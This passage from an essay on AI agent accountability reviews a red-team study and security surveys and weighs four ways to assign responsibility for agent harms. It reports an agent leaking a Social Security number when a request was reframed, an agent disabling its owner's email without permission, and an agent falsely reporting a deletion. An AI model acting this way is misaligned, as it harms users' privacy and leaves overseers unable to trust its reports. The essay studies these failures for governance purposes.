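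The argument is strongest for harm that no reasonable check by anyone would have prevented. Matthias holds that nobody is to blame in such cases and society shares the loss. His example is a technician on Earth who loses a remotely driven vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where signals take 20 minutes to arrive. For most updates, somebody could have checked, so the practical question is who should have.

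### An experiment with five candidates for blame

*Agents of Chaos* offers some of the most detailed evidence on how responsibility becomes unclear. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw in a laboratory for two weeks in early 2026. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

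The report describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents mostly resisted. In one case, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed the number when asked to forward the whole email thread. In another, a person who did not own the agent told it a secret and wanted the secret deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it disabled its owner's email instead. Shapira and colleagues describe this step as resetting an account in one passage and as deleting the entire mail server in another.

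They then ask who was at fault and offer five candidates:

- the person who made the request
- the agent that carried it out
- the owner who had not set up access controls
- the developers of OpenClaw, who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands
- the model provider, whose training left the model open to such pressure

Shapira and colleagues do not choose between the five candidates, and conclude that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". The claim that responsibility is not clearly attributable seems too strong for this case. The agent is not a serious candidate, since they use "responsibility" to mean human and institutional accountability. Of the four others, the owner could have prevented the damage most easily, by not letting strangers give the agent orders. The developers could have made that restriction the default.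 Several parties could have prevented the harm, which is an argument for joint responsibility rather than for an accountability gap.

The second half is more convincing. An owner seeking redress from the person who made the request must first identify that person, but the agents could not reliably verify who was giving them orders. When one agent's action triggers another's, the chain is even harder to follow.

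The study shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are, because the researchers were looking for them and one instance of each was enough. The agents also had much wider permissions than a careful company would allow. Some scheduled tasks failed because of bugs, and on 10 February, during the experiment, the team upgraded the harness, OpenClaw, to a version that fixed part of the problem. Failures from before and after the upgrade may therefore not be comparable.

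### What the surveys count

Surveys suggest that many companies have the conditions for an accountability gap. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports the Cloud Security Alliance's online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted that January. In the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they did not know about, and 65% had experienced at least one agent-related incident. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically.

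Token Security commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It sells software that finds and controls AI agents, so high figures help its business. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses this in its press release, which also makes one result sound worse than it is. It says 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems, but respondents said only that they had discovered such agents in the past year. An agent that a company has found and registered is no longer unknown, though the company may well have others.

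The release reports data exposure for 61% and financial losses for 35%, and adds that every respondent suffered some material impact. That makes sense only if these figures cover just the 65% of respondents that had incidents. On that reading, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed (0.61 × 0.65), and about 23% lost money (0.35 × 0.65).

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found a lower incident rate, with 47% reporting a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which also sells security for agents, commissioned it. The 18-percentage-point difference may come from different samples or from the wording, since an "incident related to agents" can be an ordinary outage. Aembit, which sponsored the survey on identities and access, sells software for managing both.

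The published results support the claim that many companies do not know which agents they run. The results do not show whether anyone was held accountable for the incidents, so there is still no reliable estimate of how often accountability gaps occur.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to name one accountable owner at the deployer, as the Cloud Security Alliance's framework does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that "the deployer owns the deployment". The deployer decides how much authority the agent has, which evidence to keep and which risks to accept. The paper adds that liability alone is not enough, because the organisation has to build accountability into the deployment before the agent acts. An agent that moves money needs much more of this built-in accountability than one that can only read data, which may need little.

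This closes the gap left by a careless hand-over, but the owner still cannot repair the model. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) summarises a theorem by Braham and van Hees that suggests why single ownership is hard to reconcile with shared decisions. It concerns groups whose members separately judge options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. If such a group never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility, one member must determine the decision alone. The theorem does not apply directly to an insurer and its suppliers, because they are not a voting committee, but it suggests that a single owner can fairly answer for everything only if it also controls everything.

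Choosing the owner is also difficult. Thompson wants named overseers who watch for structural faults, can recommend changes, and are both independent and knowledgeable, but those last two qualities conflict. The developer who built the claims agent knows the most about it but is its least independent judge, while an outside auditor may not know that the agent ever referred doubtful claims to handlers.

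Heavier duties on providers would cover problems that deployers cannot detect or fix. Providers would have to announce changes in behaviour, publish tests for each version and keep old versions running long enough to compare them with new ones. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers need technical means to monitor and override their agents as well as disclosure. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add an economic reason for mandatory duties in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. Testing how components behave together benefits everyone, but each company bears the cost of its own tests, so without a requirement it is rational for each company to do none.

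The main objection is that a provider cannot test thousands of configurations it has never seen. The provider might respond with long lists of warnings that few customers read, and deployers might check less if they believed the provider had already checked for them. Duties on model providers would also not cover the supplier of the insurer's document reader.

A third approach divides responsibility in proportion to control. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as

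κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without that party's decisions]

A party's share is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The standard for foresight is what a reasonably informed company in the same role would have expected, so a provider gains nothing by avoiding tests. Any responsibility left over falls on institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap and failed to, so that all the shares add up to 1.

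This remedy is the fairest of the four in theory but the hardest to use. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly, and suggest estimating it from logs and by replaying events with one element changed. Replaying the insurer's claims without the update requires the old model, so the comparison becomes impossible once the provider retires it.

The fourth remedy is provenance, a record of which component did what, in which version and on whose authority. Hu and colleagues want systems to produce this record continuously so that somebody can intervene before the harm is complete. They call it the only viable basis for making responsibility computable, but some kinds of accountability do not require it. The Air Canada tribunal held the airline liable without a record of how its chatbot had produced the wrong answer. Provenance matters more afterwards, when the company that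 paid wants to recover money from its suppliers.

Researchers disagree about whether agents should help to write these records. Jenkins and colleagues propose agents that report their own contribution to failures. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* dismisses agents' self-explanations as a mirage produced afterwards, and would accept only records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time. Ash's false report of a deletion supports the second view. An agent's report may still be a useful reason to investigate, but the insurer should get its evidence of a payment from the payment system.

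### The insurer's loss under each remedy

What happens to the €12,000 that the insurer lost in the first month after the model update depends on the remedy. The calculation below assumes, as in the original example, that the handlers would have refused all 40 claims.

The model provider released the new version, the platform provider adopted it, and the insurer let the agent pay without approval. If any one of them had decided otherwise, these payments would not have gone out, so each party has a κ of 1 − 0 = 1. If all three could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility is left for institutions, each bears a third, or €4,000. If the model provider could not have foreseen it, its share falls to zero and the other two bear €6,000 each.

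| Remedy | Who bears the €12,000 | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| One owner at the deployer | The insurer | A named manager has to explain the loss and has a reason to count referrals |
| Heavier duties on providers | A provider that failed to warn or test; otherwise the insurer | The insurer learns what to check before the new version arrives |
| Responsibility in proportion to control | €4,000 each, or €6,000 each for two parties | Every party that contributed has a reason to be careful |
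| Provenance | No answer | The parties can establish the version, date and permission behind each payment |

If the platform's work were split between two companies and both had to approve the new version, the formula would count four parties and reduce the insurer's share to €3,000, even though the insurer's conduct had not changed. A court would probably look at how careless each party was, which κ does not measure.

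The two rules differ most when the provider gives a clear warning and the insurer ignores it. Under a duty to warn, the provider has met its obligation, so the insurer bears the whole loss. Under the proportional rule, the provider still pays €4,000, because its update was still a cause and its warning proves that it foresaw the harm. That seems wrong, because it would discourage useful updates and give providers a reason to write vaguer warnings.

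Naming an owner still leaves the insurer with the €12,000 loss, and it gives the model provider no additional reason to test for the next failure.

It would make sense to start with the insurer, which should answer to policyholders for everything the agent does and name a manager with the authority to stop it. That manager can also settle hand-overs inside the company and keep the list of agents. The model and platform providers should be obliged to give the insurer notice, test results and repairs, because nobody else can. Whoever runs a component should keep its records and store copies of the important ones where the agent cannot access them. Dividing a loss according to how much each party contributed to it makes sense only when the loss is large enough to justify the investigation, and €12,000 probably is not.

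None of this would stop the repair firms' pricing agents on the open network, because no company there has authority over the rest. Reid and colleagues describe such problems as coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Closing them therefore falls to governments. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body could begin by pooling the information that companies already have to report under the AI Act. An authority with reports from many insurers might notice that repair quotes were rising together, but it would still need the legal power to act.
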